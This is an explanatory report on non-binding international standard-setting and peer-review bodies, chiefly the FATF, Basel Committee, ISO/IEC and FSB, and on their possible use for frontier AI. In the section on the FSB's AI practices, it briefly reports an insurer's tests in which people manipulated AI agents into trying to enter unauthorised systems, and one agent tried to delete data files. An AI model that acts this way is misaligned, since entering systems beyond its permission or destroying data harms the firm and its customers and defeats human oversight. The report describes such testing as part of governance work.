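# International standard-setting and peer assessment bodies without binding authority, and their use for frontier AI

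## What are these bodies, and what does it mean that they cannot bind anyone?

International standard-setting and peer assessment bodies are organisations in which governments, regulators or firms agree how members should act and then check one another's compliance. Many are non-binding, meaning their standards and recommendations create no legal duty for members. The best known is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Others deal with bank supervision, nuclear power or public health. Since 2023, researchers and governments have asked whether such a body could do similar work for the most capable AI systems.

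South Africa is an example of how a non-binding report can lead to changes in law. Between April 2019 and June 2021, the FATF examined the country's defences against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its report, published in October 2021, listed 20 deficiencies in South African law, measured against the FATF's 40 Recommendations. In December 2022, President Cyril Ramaphosa signed two acts that amended six statutes, on subjects from trusts and companies to terrorism. According to National Treasury's *Enactment of key anti-money laundering and combating of terror financing laws*, the acts addressed 15 of the 20 deficiencies, and non-legislative steps would address the other five. Some of the new provisions took effect two days after they appeared in the Gazette.

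South Africa could have ignored the FATF's report without breaking any law. *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) commits members to implement the Recommendations in full and undergo published reviews, but it states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations, so the commitment is political. The government was worried about the grey list, the FATF's public list of countries with serious deficiencies that have agreed to fix them under increased monitoring. In the *General Laws Amendment Bill debate*, the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, told the National Assembly that the bill responded to the FATF's findings and the risk of "greylisting". He also said that rooting out financial crime mattered more, and he may well have been sincere, since the country was recovering from a period in which its law enforcement agencies had been badly weakened. Still, the Treasury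 was matching amendments to FATF findings one by one, and it is hard to explain these particular acts, or their December timing, without the report.

Despite the new laws, the FATF put South Africa on the list in February 2023 and agreed with the government on a plan of 22 action items. It removed the country 32 months later, in October 2025, after a visit by reviewers, according to National Treasury's *South Africa exiting FATF greylist* (2025). By June 2026 the next review had begun and Parliament's finance committee had another bill before it, amending four statutes, according to Moonstone's *Latest FATF review puts South Africa under a harsher spotlight*. The process takes so long partly because the FATF judges effectiveness as well as technical compliance. Technical compliance means that the required laws, rules and powers exist on paper, which a parliament can achieve in a few months.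 Effectiveness means that they produce the intended results in practice, such as successful prosecutions, which take longer to accumulate.

### The basic terms

A standard is a written statement of what a country, regulator or firm should do, which someone can use to judge its conduct. The FATF calls its standards Recommendations, with a capital letter, but a recommendation in a review is a specific thing that the reviewers want the country to fix.

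In a peer review, members examine another member's performance and issue findings and recommendations. A mutual evaluation is a peer review in which every member is assessed in turn against the same standard. The FATF uses this term for the review South Africa went through. Assessors are the people who examine a country or firm for a review body.

Soft law is the common name for written international commitments that governments intend as guides to conduct but that have no legal force. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes considerable disagreement about the term. Legal positivists tend to reject it because they define law as binding. Scholars who explain law by the interests of states keep the distinction between binding and non-binding commitments, because a government risks more of its reputation when it makes a promise in binding language. Others care mainly about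 what happens after a text is adopted, and they find a sharp distinction of little use because even domestic statutes vary greatly in how much they change behaviour.

### Legal force, monitoring and cost

Much of this disagreement is easier to handle if the question "is it law?" is split into smaller ones. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales. Obligation is how far a commitment is legally binding. Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties to interpret and apply the rule, or to settle disputes about it. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement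 on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. On this scheme, technical standards are highly precise but carry little obligation.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition. If "law" already meant "rules that states obey", nobody could investigate whether making a rule binding leads states to obey it. They also kept content separate from form, since a declaration with no legal force can have exactly the same wording as a treaty.

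Three questions about review bodies need separate answers: whether the text is legally binding, whether anyone monitors compliance, and whether non-compliance has consequences for the offender. People often conflate them, assuming that binding rules are enforced and that breaking non-binding ones has no consequences. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman observes that states choose an agreement's legal form, dispute procedures and monitoring separately. The table applies the three questions to seven bodies or programmes whose standards or reviews are voluntary and, for contrast, to the treaty-based International Civil Aviation Organization.

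| Body | Founded | Who faces assessment | Does the text bind in law? | Does anyone monitor compliance? | What does non-compliance cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force | 1989 | States and other jurisdictions | No | Yes, through published mutual evaluations | Possible public listing, and market reaction to it |
| Financial Stability Board | 2009 | Member jurisdictions and their regulators | No | Yes, through peer reviews | Mainly reputation |
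| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | 1974 | Regulators, through the banking rules they issue | No | Yes, through published assessments of national rules | Mainly reputation |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | 1961 | States | Its recommendations do not; some of its other instruments do | Often, through peer reviews in particular policy fields | Mainly reputation |
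| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | 1947 and 1906 | Firms that seek a certificate | No, unless a law or contract adopts the standard | Only where a firm seeks certification, and then outside auditors do it | Loss of the certificate, and of buyers who require it |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators | 1989 | Firms that run nuclear plants | No | Yes, through confidential peer reviews | Pressure from fellow operators |
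| World Health Organization's voluntary reviews of health emergency readiness | 2016 | States | The review does not; the International Health Regulations behind it do | Only where a state volunteers | No penalty |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | 1947, under a 1944 treaty | States | Yes, though a state may give notice that its own rules differ | Yes, through safety audits | Published safety concerns; other states may restrict the country's airlines |

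Legal force is a poor guide to the other columns. The health regulations are binding, yet a government faces no penalty for declining a voluntary review of its readiness. The FATF's standards are not binding, but it has the most elaborate system of consequences among the non-binding bodies here. Besides the grey list, it keeps a black list of high-risk countries and asks members to take protective measures against them. Both lists can also lead to market enforcement, which is pressure from banks, investors or buyers who treat a poor assessment as a sign of risk. How much a listing costs a country is disputed.

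Standards from these bodies can still involve binding obligations in two ways. First, a non-binding standard may repeat an obligation that is already binding for another reason. The FATF, for instance, also assesses how well countries carry out the financial provisions of United Nations Security Council resolutions on terrorism and weapons proliferation. Second, and more important in daily life, these bodies have no legal authority over states, but once a state writes a standard into its own statutes, the people and firms under its jurisdiction must comply. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) describes this arrangement at the Basel Committee, whose conclusions have no legal force and which relies on each national authority to put them into effect in whatever way suits its own system. A bank that then breaks the national rule is breaking ordinary law.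 South African trusts and companies are in much the same position with their new duties to disclose who really owns or controls them.

### Why states choose informal bodies

Governments increasingly write rules in forms that do not bind them, which seems odd if they want the rules kept. One such form is the informal intergovernmental organisation, which Vabulas and Snidal defined in 2011 as a group of states that meets regularly around a shared purpose, without a founding treaty or an independent secretariat. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count 27 of these organisations in 1990 and more than 140 by the time they wrote, while the number of formal ones rose only from 320 to 340.

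The FATF and the Basel Committee both appeared on Vabulas and Snidal's 2011 list, although neither is purely informal. Both have a secretariat; the FATF's is at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal 2020) presents a later, stricter dataset that covers only bodies with neither a treaty nor a permanent secretariat. Bodies that write standards and run reviews therefore tend to be informal in law but have a permanent staff.

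The most obvious advantage of a non-binding body is speed. A treaty must be negotiated, signed and then ratified, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature, and amending it can mean repeating much of this process. FATF ministers approved their current mandate on 12 April 2019, and it took effect the same day. The plenary, the meeting of all members that adopts the standards, convenes at least three times a year and can revise them without any parliament's approval. Parliaments become involved later, as South Africa's did, when a government needs domestic legislation to meet a standard that officials have already agreed. This is efficient, but it means legislators vote on a text whose main provisions they had little part in shaping.

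A government that joins also gives up little autonomy, and it can adjust its position if the rule turns out badly. This flexibility matters most when nobody is sure what the right rule is, or when members want different things from the same forum. Vabulas and Snidal (2011) add that informality gives governments more control over information, whether they want to keep a discussion private or open it to outsiders. Abbott and colleagues decline to rank harder law above softer law, because a looser arrangement may suit parties whose interests diverge.

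Informal bodies can still make collective decisions. In *Soft Pooling*, Abbott and Biersteker (2024) distinguish pooling, where states decide together, from delegation, where they authorise an international body to act. Scholars often confuse the two. The FATF does a good deal of pooling. Its plenary decides by consensus, and its secretariat takes instructions from a president the members choose.

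Guzman argues that states make their promises less credible when they choose soft law or leave out monitoring or dispute settlement. According to Shaffer and Pollack, he explains that states accept this because they are unsure whether they will be able to comply, and breaking a softer promise does less damage to their reputation. So the lack of binding force that attracts governments also makes their commitments less valuable to others. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) conclude that states still need formal organisations when they want central operating capacity or stronger commitments. Peer review is partly a way to recover some of the lost credibility, because it lets other members find out who is keeping their promises.

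Most of these informal bodies have lasted. Of the 149 informal organisations in the 2020 dataset, 130 still existed in some form in 2017. The other 13 per cent had ended without a replacement, compared with 34 per cent of the formal organisations that states created between 1815 and 2015. This comparison favours the informal organisations, which are younger on average and have had less time to fail, and survival is weak evidence of usefulness. Thirty-six of the informal organisations had become more formal by adding a treaty, a secretariat or both. The FATF has also become somewhat more formal. It began as a temporary task force, and since 2020 its mandate has had no end date.

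States might also prefer informality for less comfortable reasons. Vabulas and Snidal (2011) note that members can see an informal club as a helpful supplement to the formal organisation, while outsiders, who are presented with its decisions after they are made, can see it as a rival. The FATF had 36 member jurisdictions and two member organisations in 2019, but its standards reach nearly every country through nine regional bodies. Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments sometimes promote soft law in order to undermine a treaty they dislike. They add that when powerful states disagree, discussion in soft-law forums can turn into strategic bargaining and lose the openness that was supposed to be its strength. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, raises the possibility that many informal bodies are poorly matched to the problems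 they face. The popularity of these bodies with governments therefore does not show that they suit a given task.

### Frontier AI

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a developer is a company that builds such systems. AI researchers usually use "evaluation" to mean a technical trial of what a system can do or tends to do. In this report, such a trial is called a model test, to distinguish it from a mutual evaluation, which examines a country.

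Interest in a non-binding body for AI arises because rules are national, while AI products and accidents cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would set international safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. In June 2026, heads of government and AI executives at the G7 summit discussed a forum for standards on advanced models. Days earlier, the US government had cut off foreign access to two of the developer Anthropic's models on security grounds. Semafor reported, citing an OpenAI official, that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. Ho and colleagues had compared their proposed organisation to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International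 Atomic Energy Agency. The aviation and atomic energy agencies are based on treaties, while the FATF and the Financial Stability Board are not.

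## How does a body with no legal power write a standard, and how does the standard gain force?

Most of the people who write the Basel Committee's banking standards work for the agencies that will later apply them. Standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are written by technical experts, many of them company employees, who sit on committees on behalf of their countries. Neither group can oblige anyone to use what it writes. But once bank supervisors have agreed a standard in Basel, they can usually start turning it into a rule in their own countries, while the experts at ISO and IEC depend on customers or regulators to take up theirs.

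### Basel: supervisors draft rules for their own banks

According to *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial regulator, KNF, the Basel Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or banking supervisors. Its best-known standards set how much capital a bank needs, which is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who bear losses before depositors do. Experts from the member agencies draft the text in working groups, which any member may join. They also ask banks to estimate how a proposed rule would affect their balance sheets. The Basel Committee's *Policy development and implementation review* explains that these quantitative impact studies help the Committee set the numbers in the rule.

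The Committee must then publish the draft standard and invite comments. Under the Basel Committee's charter (2018), the comment period is normally 90 days, or 45 for technical amendments, and the Committee publishes the responses online unless respondents ask for confidentiality. Members adopt the final text by consensus, so a determined minority can delay it. The Committee also submits major decisions to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement.

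The charter says that each member's representative should have the authority to commit their institution. Members promise to write the standards into domestic rules by a date the Committee sets, and to undergo reviews that check whether they have. The standards are minimums, so members may go beyond them. Members that cannot copy a standard word for word should come as close as they can.

The time needed to write a standard varies widely. The Committee published its first proposal for Basel II, a major revision of its capital rules, in June 1999 and the finished text in June 2004. Basel III, which responded to the 2008 financial crisis, took only a year from draft to publication in December 2010, presumably in part because banks in members' countries had just failed.

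Countries can take longer to adopt a standard than it took to draft. The Committee agreed the last large part of Basel III in December 2017, for use from January 2022, and then postponed the start by a year because of the pandemic. The European Union began to apply most of it in January 2025, and the United Kingdom chose to start in January 2027. US regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and, after fierce opposition from banks, announced in September 2024 that they would rework it. Supervisors who had agreed with one another still needed agreement from their own politicians and industries.

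### ISO and IEC: stages and ballots

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are government agencies, and others are private organisations, such as DIN in Germany and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which set up a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, in 2017.

A standard passes through six stages, listed in Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), a Norwegian training course: proposal, preparation, committee, enquiry, approval and publication. In practice it goes roughly like this:

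1. A national body or another eligible sponsor proposes a project. The committee's participating members vote on it, by default over 12 weeks. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and a handful of countries must also promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The committee sends the draft to national bodies for comment, by default for eight weeks, and revises it until its leaders judge that there is consensus. ISO and IEC define this as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues. It need not be unanimous.
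4. National bodies vote on the enquiry draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. A final ballot of eight weeks follows, with the same thresholds, and then publication.

The default periods for voting and comment alone add up to 40 weeks. ISO lets committees choose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months for the whole project. NFPA's *ISO project development flowchart* shows that a mature proposal may skip the preparatory and committee stages, and that an enquiry draft with no votes against it may skip the final ballot. Norway's course teaches that national bodies which voted yes at the enquiry should vote yes again unless the draft has changed substantially, which discourages late reversals.

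SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI that follows the same pattern as ISO's older standards for quality and information security. An organisation must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor results and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An outside auditor can then issue a certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

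Such a certificate means only that an auditor found a working management system. The standard does not limit what a model may be able to do or set a level of safety that it must reach, so two developers with very different appetites for risk could both pass. But a standard about management goes out of date slowly. If SC 42 had included numerical limits for particular models, many of them would have been out of date before the final ballot.

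### The Financial Action Task Force in 2001

A non-binding body can move much faster than this. On September 11, 2001, the FATF had standards on money laundering but none devoted to terrorist financing. It called an extraordinary plenary in Washington and adopted eight Special Recommendations by the end of October, about seven weeks after the attacks. Among other things, it asked countries to make terrorist financing a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and require banks to report suspicious transactions. Members agreed to assess themselves by the end of the year and to comply by June 2002.

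Some of the speed came from the FATF's small size and informality. It had 29 member jurisdictions and two regional organisations at the time, and their officials already knew one another. Much of the content also existed already. The United Nations had adopted a convention against terrorist financing in 1999, and on 28 September 2001 the Security Council had ordered all states to criminalise the activity and freeze the assets involved. So the FATF was partly adding a way to check whether states met duties they already had.

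The speed also meant that countries had to start complying with recommendations of a sentence or two each before the FATF had explained in detail what several of them meant. It issued its interpretive note on wire transfers in February 2003 and the one on non-profit organisations in February 2006. The original text called non-profits "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, and the FATF dropped that description only in 2016, after years of complaints from charities.

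This precedent should encourage people who want quick international standards on frontier AI, though perhaps less than it first seems. A small group of governments can agree on a short text within weeks if a shock has given them a common purpose. In 2001 the governments also had a fairly clear idea of what they wanted countries to do. Governments could agree just as quickly that developers must test models for dangerous capabilities, but they would still have to work out which tests to use and what result should stop a release.

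### Who has a voice

Central bank governors from ten countries founded the Basel Committee, and until 2009 it had members from only 13 countries. That group wrote Basel II, which roughly a hundred other countries then adopted or planned to adopt. Membership is wider now, but the charter still ties it to the importance of a country's banking sector for international financial stability. This is a sensible test of which countries can cause a global crisis, but a poor guide to which will be affected by the rules. Supervisors from other countries can comment through a consultative group or attend working groups as observers, but they have no part in the final decision.

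Critics of such networks say they lack any real legitimacy or accountability. Barr and Miller (2006) examine this complaint in the case of Basel and are more sympathetic to the Committee than most. They point out that the Committee consults in public and that national regulators usually consult again before making a rule, so the public has two chances to object. This defence is fair where the second consultation can change the outcome, but a poor country is less free to reject a standard if it expects foreign investors or lenders to ask about its Basel compliance.

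ISO looks far more open because each national body has one vote regardless of the country's size, but money is an obstacle to taking part. Employers generally pay for the experts' time and travel, and a company with a product at stake has more reason to pay than a university or a consumer group. Only about 40 of ISO's roughly 170 national bodies take a full part in SC 42. Even Norway, a rich country, tends to abstain when it has no national interest, expertise or consensus on a subject, according to Standard Norge's course. To help developing countries, ISO provides for "twinning", in which two national bodies partner to build up the capacity of one of them.

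The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli gave an influential account of who shapes international standards in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They studied ISO, IEC and the private board that writes international accounting standards. They argue that once everyone treats one organisation as the source of global rules, market power matters less than one would expect. In their account, those who hear about a proposal early and arrive with an agreed position have the most influence, and this depends on how a country organises standard-setting at home. European countries typically have a single national body that gathers the views of its industries and presents them to the international organisation. In the United States, hundreds of private organisations compete to write product standards, and ANSI has limited control over them. In Büthe and Mattli's surveys, European firms generally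 reported more success than American ones in influencing international product standards.

Accounting is a useful check on Büthe and Mattli's argument, because there the United States had one dominant domestic body and European countries had a patchwork. They found that the United States had the advantage in that field, which makes it hard to attribute their results to Europeans being better at committee work. They also reject the idea that private standard-setting is a neutral search for the best technical answer. Firms that lose have to redesign products or change their methods, while the winners have to change little.

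It is unclear whether AI will follow the same pattern, because ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat and the leading American developers are few and rich enough to send experts everywhere. But Büthe and Mattli's mechanism would still apply to everyone else. A government that wants a say in frontier AI standards needs people who read the first draft, because most of the text is settled by the enquiry ballot.

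### How a voluntary text hardens

A standard gains force most directly when a country copies it into national law, as South Africa did in 2022 after its FATF review. The EU did this with Basel III through its Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013. Basel standards are meant for internationally active banks, but the EU applied its regulation to nearly all banks, including small local ones. Countries outside the Basel Committee also copy its standards, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* describes, although they never promised to.

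Lawmakers can also refer to a standard without copying its text into the law. Sometimes a law requires firms to follow a named standard, but more often it offers them an advantage for doing so. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a European "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. It may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it meets those requirements. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first enacted, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the benchmarks for judging whether a company's risk management was reasonable.

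The EU has been unwilling to use ISO/IEC 42001 in this way as it stands. The standard helps an organisation manage risks in light of its own objectives, while the AI Act covers the risks that products pose to people's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies therefore began writing a separate standard for quality management under the Act. SC 42 had produced a standard that companies could use but that did not meet the regulators' needs, which is a warning against drafting one text for all purposes.

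Contracts can also make a standard binding, without legislation. A hospital or ministry that buys AI software can require its supplier to be certified to the standard, and the supplier then breaches the contract if it lets the certificate lapse.

When laws refer to standards, access becomes a problem, because ISO and IEC sell their standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission had to disclose several harmonised standards on toy safety. It reasoned that the standards were part of EU law and that people must be able to read the law.

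World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give international standards further weight. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their product regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Peru used these rules against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species. A voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food standards body, allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier such as "Pacific". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru and held that a standard could count under the agreement even if it had not been adopted by consensus.

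This route has limits for AI. The agreement covers goods, and a frontier model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services only has a weaker instruction to take account of international standards. The standard-setter must also be open. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to recognise a body that countries could join only by invitation. ISO would pass that test, but a forum of G7 governments and a few invited developers, like the one leaders discussed in June 2026, probably would not, however good its standards were.

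The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have given financial standards a different kind of force. Since 1999 they have jointly examined countries' financial systems, partly by comparing them with standards such as the Basel Committee's Core Principles for banking supervision. In 2010 the IMF made these examinations mandatory for 25 jurisdictions with especially important financial sectors. The two institutions also adopted the FATF's Recommendations as a benchmark, first in a pilot in 2002 and permanently from 2004. The IMF may make fixing a weakness a condition of a loan, even if the borrowing country had no part in writing the standard. No lender has comparable leverage over the countries where the leading AI developers work, so this route is the least likely to carry over to frontier AI.

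### The Financial Stability Board's practices on AI

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for banks, insurers and other financial institutions that adopt AI. They cover matters such as board oversight, data quality, human supervision and dependence on outside suppliers. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes them as a menu and states that they are not intended to establish an international standard. The Basel Committee also uses the label "sound practices" for texts that describe what institutions already do rather than set minimum requirements. The FSB likewise illustrated its menu with case studies from real firms.

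The FSB also said in its press release that it had not developed the practices for recent risks from frontier AI models, although some would help institutions respond to them. Many readers would have expected the draft to address those risks, given its timing. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* placed the draft amid growing concern about cyber security, prompted partly by Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos system.

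The process was quick for financial regulation. The public had six weeks to comment, less than half the Basel Committee's normal period. The respondents listed by the FSB included bank associations from the United States, Germany and Spain, an association for South Africa's savings industry and several small AI firms. The final version appeared on 15 October, 18 weeks after the draft. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official who chairs the responsible FSB committee, had described it as a US deliverable for the G20.

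Comments led the FSB to change the text. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It now advises firms to clearly define when an agent must ask a human for approval. The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one case study in which a life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

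The final practices remain voluntary, and the FSB says that it will update them as the technology changes, but they may still gain force in practice. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, predicted that they would influence supervisory practice and advised financial institutions to compare their own governance with them. Bank examiners who need questions to ask about AI can now draw them from practices that their own agency has endorsed, and a bank that departs from those practices will want to be able to explain why.

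This would affect AI developers only indirectly. The twelfth practice is for institutions to manage their dependence on outside AI suppliers, including how well the product performs and how transparent it is. If enough large banks asked the same few developers the same questions, they could obtain information that no regulator currently requires. But as customers, they would ask whether a model is reliable enough for a bank, and a model that met all their requirements could still be used to help attack a power grid.

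## How does a mutual evaluation work, step by step?

The FATF began with a declaration that the G7 leaders issued in Paris in July 1989. They were worried about drug money and called for a task force of their own countries and others with an interest in the problem, to report by April 1990. Its 16 original members were the G7 countries, eight others and the European Commission. The task force produced 40 Recommendations on time and continued to exist afterward. It now has 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through the nine regional bodies.

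FATF members began evaluating one another in the early 1990s, and the fifth round started in 2024. Singapore was among the first few countries evaluated in this round, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. The FATF's report, *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), is a useful example because the country has a capable government and still did poorly in some areas.

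### The two scores

Each country receives 40 grades for technical compliance, one for each Recommendation. It also receives 11 grades for effectiveness, one for each "Immediate Outcome", a result such as convicting money launderers or recovering criminal assets.

| Score | Grade | What it means | Singapore's grades in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance | Compliant | No shortcomings | 24 |
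| Technical compliance | Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings | 14 |
| Technical compliance | Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | 2 |
| Technical compliance | Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | 0 |
| Effectiveness | High | Minor improvements needed | 0 |
| Effectiveness | Substantial | Moderate improvements needed | 7 |
| Effectiveness | Moderate | Major improvements needed | 4 |
| Effectiveness | Low | Fundamental improvements needed | 0 |

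"Moderate" sounds better than it is, since it is the second-worst grade for effectiveness.

The FATF introduced the separate effectiveness grades in 2013, for its fourth round. In the third round, assessors had given one grade per Recommendation that covered both the law and its use, so readers could not easily tell a bad law from a good law that nobody enforced. A government could also do fairly well just by passing the right laws. In a 2022 stocktake, the FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but the new grades showed that results lagged well behind. JD Supra, a legal news site, lists the weak points as investigations and prosecutions, transparency about who owns companies, and awareness of risk outside the financial sector.

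The fifth round puts still more weight on results. The trade publication AML Intelligence reported in 2022 that the plans were to evaluate countries every six years instead of every ten, pay more attention to each country's particular risks, treat banks and non-financial businesses separately, and set deadlines for recommendations. Assessors no longer re-examine all 40 Recommendations from scratch, but look again where the country has changed its rules or the FATF has changed the standard.

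A country's grade can therefore fall because the standard has changed. After its 2016 evaluation, Singapore persuaded the FATF to raise its grades on Recommendations 24 and 25, which deal with the ownership of companies and trusts. The FATF then tightened both texts, and in 2026 they were the only two Recommendations on which Singapore was graded "partially compliant".

### Before the visit

FATF (2024), the procedures manual for the current round, requires the country and the secretariat to agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary that will debate the report. The secretariat then assembles a team of assessors, usually five or six, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. Most are officials from member governments. They must pass a training course and disclose conflicts of interest, and at least one should have done an evaluation before. Singapore's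 six assessors came from Australia, China, India, Indonesia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Three reviewers, from Finland, Israel and the World Bank, checked the drafts for quality but had no power to change them.

Every member has to lend staff for evaluations, and the FATF will charge those that have not contributed their share by June 2031. So the people assessing Singapore normally work for agencies that officials from other countries will assess in turn. Their jobs give them practical knowledge that a consultant might lack, but being assessed in turn may also give them a reason to be lenient.

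The country must prove that it meets the standards. Seven months before the visit, it submits a questionnaire on changes to its laws and an account of its risks. Three months later, it sends evidence of effectiveness, such as statistics and case studies. Meanwhile, the secretariat asks other governments how well the country cooperates with them, and the country can see and respond to their answers. The assessors send the country two drafts of the technical section before the visit, which settles most arguments about the wording of statutes.

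Only laws in force by the end of the visit count towards the grades, so governments have a reason to hurry legislation through before the assessors come. Singapore brought several new money laundering provisions into force in 2024. The assessors welcomed them but repeatedly wrote that they were too recent to judge their effect. Late legislation therefore helps a country's technical compliance grades more than its effectiveness grades.

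The team also decides early which areas to examine most closely. FATF (2022), the assessors' methodology, tells them to start from the country's own risk assessment without accepting it uncritically. They write a short scoping note and try to agree on it with the country, but the assessors make the final decision. In Singapore, they chose to focus on criminal money from abroad and on the banks, company formation agents and other intermediaries that could let it in. They gave less attention to pawnbrokers, licensed moneylenders and accountants.

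These choices matter later because much of the effectiveness assessment is about whether a country's efforts match its risks. Under the methodology, context that explains a poor result does not excuse it, and assessors grade rich and poor countries on the same scale.

### The visit and the argument over the draft

A typical visit takes 13 to 16 working days, nine or ten of them filled with meetings. The team assessing Singapore visited from 1 to 18 July 2025. Assessors meet police, prosecutors, supervisors and businesses, and they can ask officials to leave the room if a banker might not speak freely in front of them. The host government has to provide an office and guard against listening devices, including during the team's own deliberations. At the closing meeting the assessors hand over a written summary of their preliminary findings.

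At least 29 weeks must then pass before the plenary debate, and the country spends much of this time disputing the assessors' findings. The assessors take about five weeks to finish a first draft, which includes proposed grades. The country has four weeks to respond, and the assessors have another four to revise. They are supposed to explain in writing which of the country's evidence they used, which they set aside and why. The country and the three reviewers comment on the second draft. The country and the assessors then meet in person, at least nine weeks before the plenary, to resolve as many disagreements as they can.

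Six weeks before the plenary, the secretariat sends the draft to every member. Other governments can now also object to grades they think are too harsh or too generous. The chairs of the FATF's working group on evaluations pick the main disputes, usually five and never more than seven. The working group discusses them first, and the plenary then spends three or four hours on the report.

The plenary can change a grade only by consensus. If members disagree, the assessors' proposed grade stands, so a country that wants a better one must persuade the whole plenary. Governments can lobby for months beforehand, but the consensus rule makes it difficult to secure a better grade at the last minute.

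After adoption, members have two weeks to raise serious concerns about quality, and the FATF reopens the text only if at least two of them identify the same problem. The FATF normally publishes the report within six weeks of the plenary. Singapore's report took longer. The plenary adopted it in February 2026, and the FATF published it in May. Failing to allow timely publication is a ground for referral to the group that handles the grey list, so a government cannot simply block a bad report by withholding consent.

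### One crime, two grades

Recommendation 3 concerns the crime of money laundering. The methodology divides it into 11 criteria, and assessors mark each as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. The law must, for example, cover people who launder the proceeds of their own crimes, apply to companies as well as individuals, and carry proportionate penalties. A lawyer can check most of this by reading the statutes. Assessors graded Singapore "compliant". An individual there faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000 (about US$370,000), or both. A company faces a fine of up to S$1 million or twice the value of the property involved, whichever is higher.

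Immediate Outcome 7 covers whether the authorities use that law to investigate launderers, convict them and punish them enough to deter others. Singapore's grade on it was only "moderate", and the FATF report takes about 15 pages to explain why.

The assessors first examined Singapore's investigations. The country opened 11,189 of them between 2020 and 2024, a very large number for a population of six million. But 82 per cent started with a complaint from a victim, and only 2 per cent with financial or other intelligence. About 91 per cent concerned fraud. One hundred were linked to corruption and 34 to tax crime, although Singapore ranks both among its main laundering threats. Its risk assessment also emphasises crimes committed abroad, yet 93 per cent of the investigations involved crimes in Singapore.

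Prosecutors charged 682 people, many of them "money mules" who had let criminals use their bank accounts. Only 12 were professional intermediaries, such as lawyers and company formation agents. The average prison sentence was 13 months, and 72 per cent of prison terms were shorter than a year. In Singapore's largest case, police arrested ten people in August 2023 over some S$3 billion linked to foreign gambling. Even there, the sentences ranged from 13 to 17 months, mostly after plea deals.

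The assessors also considered what Singapore does when it cannot prove money laundering. Since February 2024, prosecutors have been able to charge money mules with a lesser offence that does not require proof that they knew the money was criminal. They had brought 286 such prosecutions by May 2025. The assessors praised the idea but worried that prosecutors might use the lesser offence instead of charging people with laundering.

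The assessors used judgment, not a formula, to turn these facts into a grade. They weighed the weaknesses against strengths, including skilled investigators and a good conviction rate, and concluded that major improvements were necessary.

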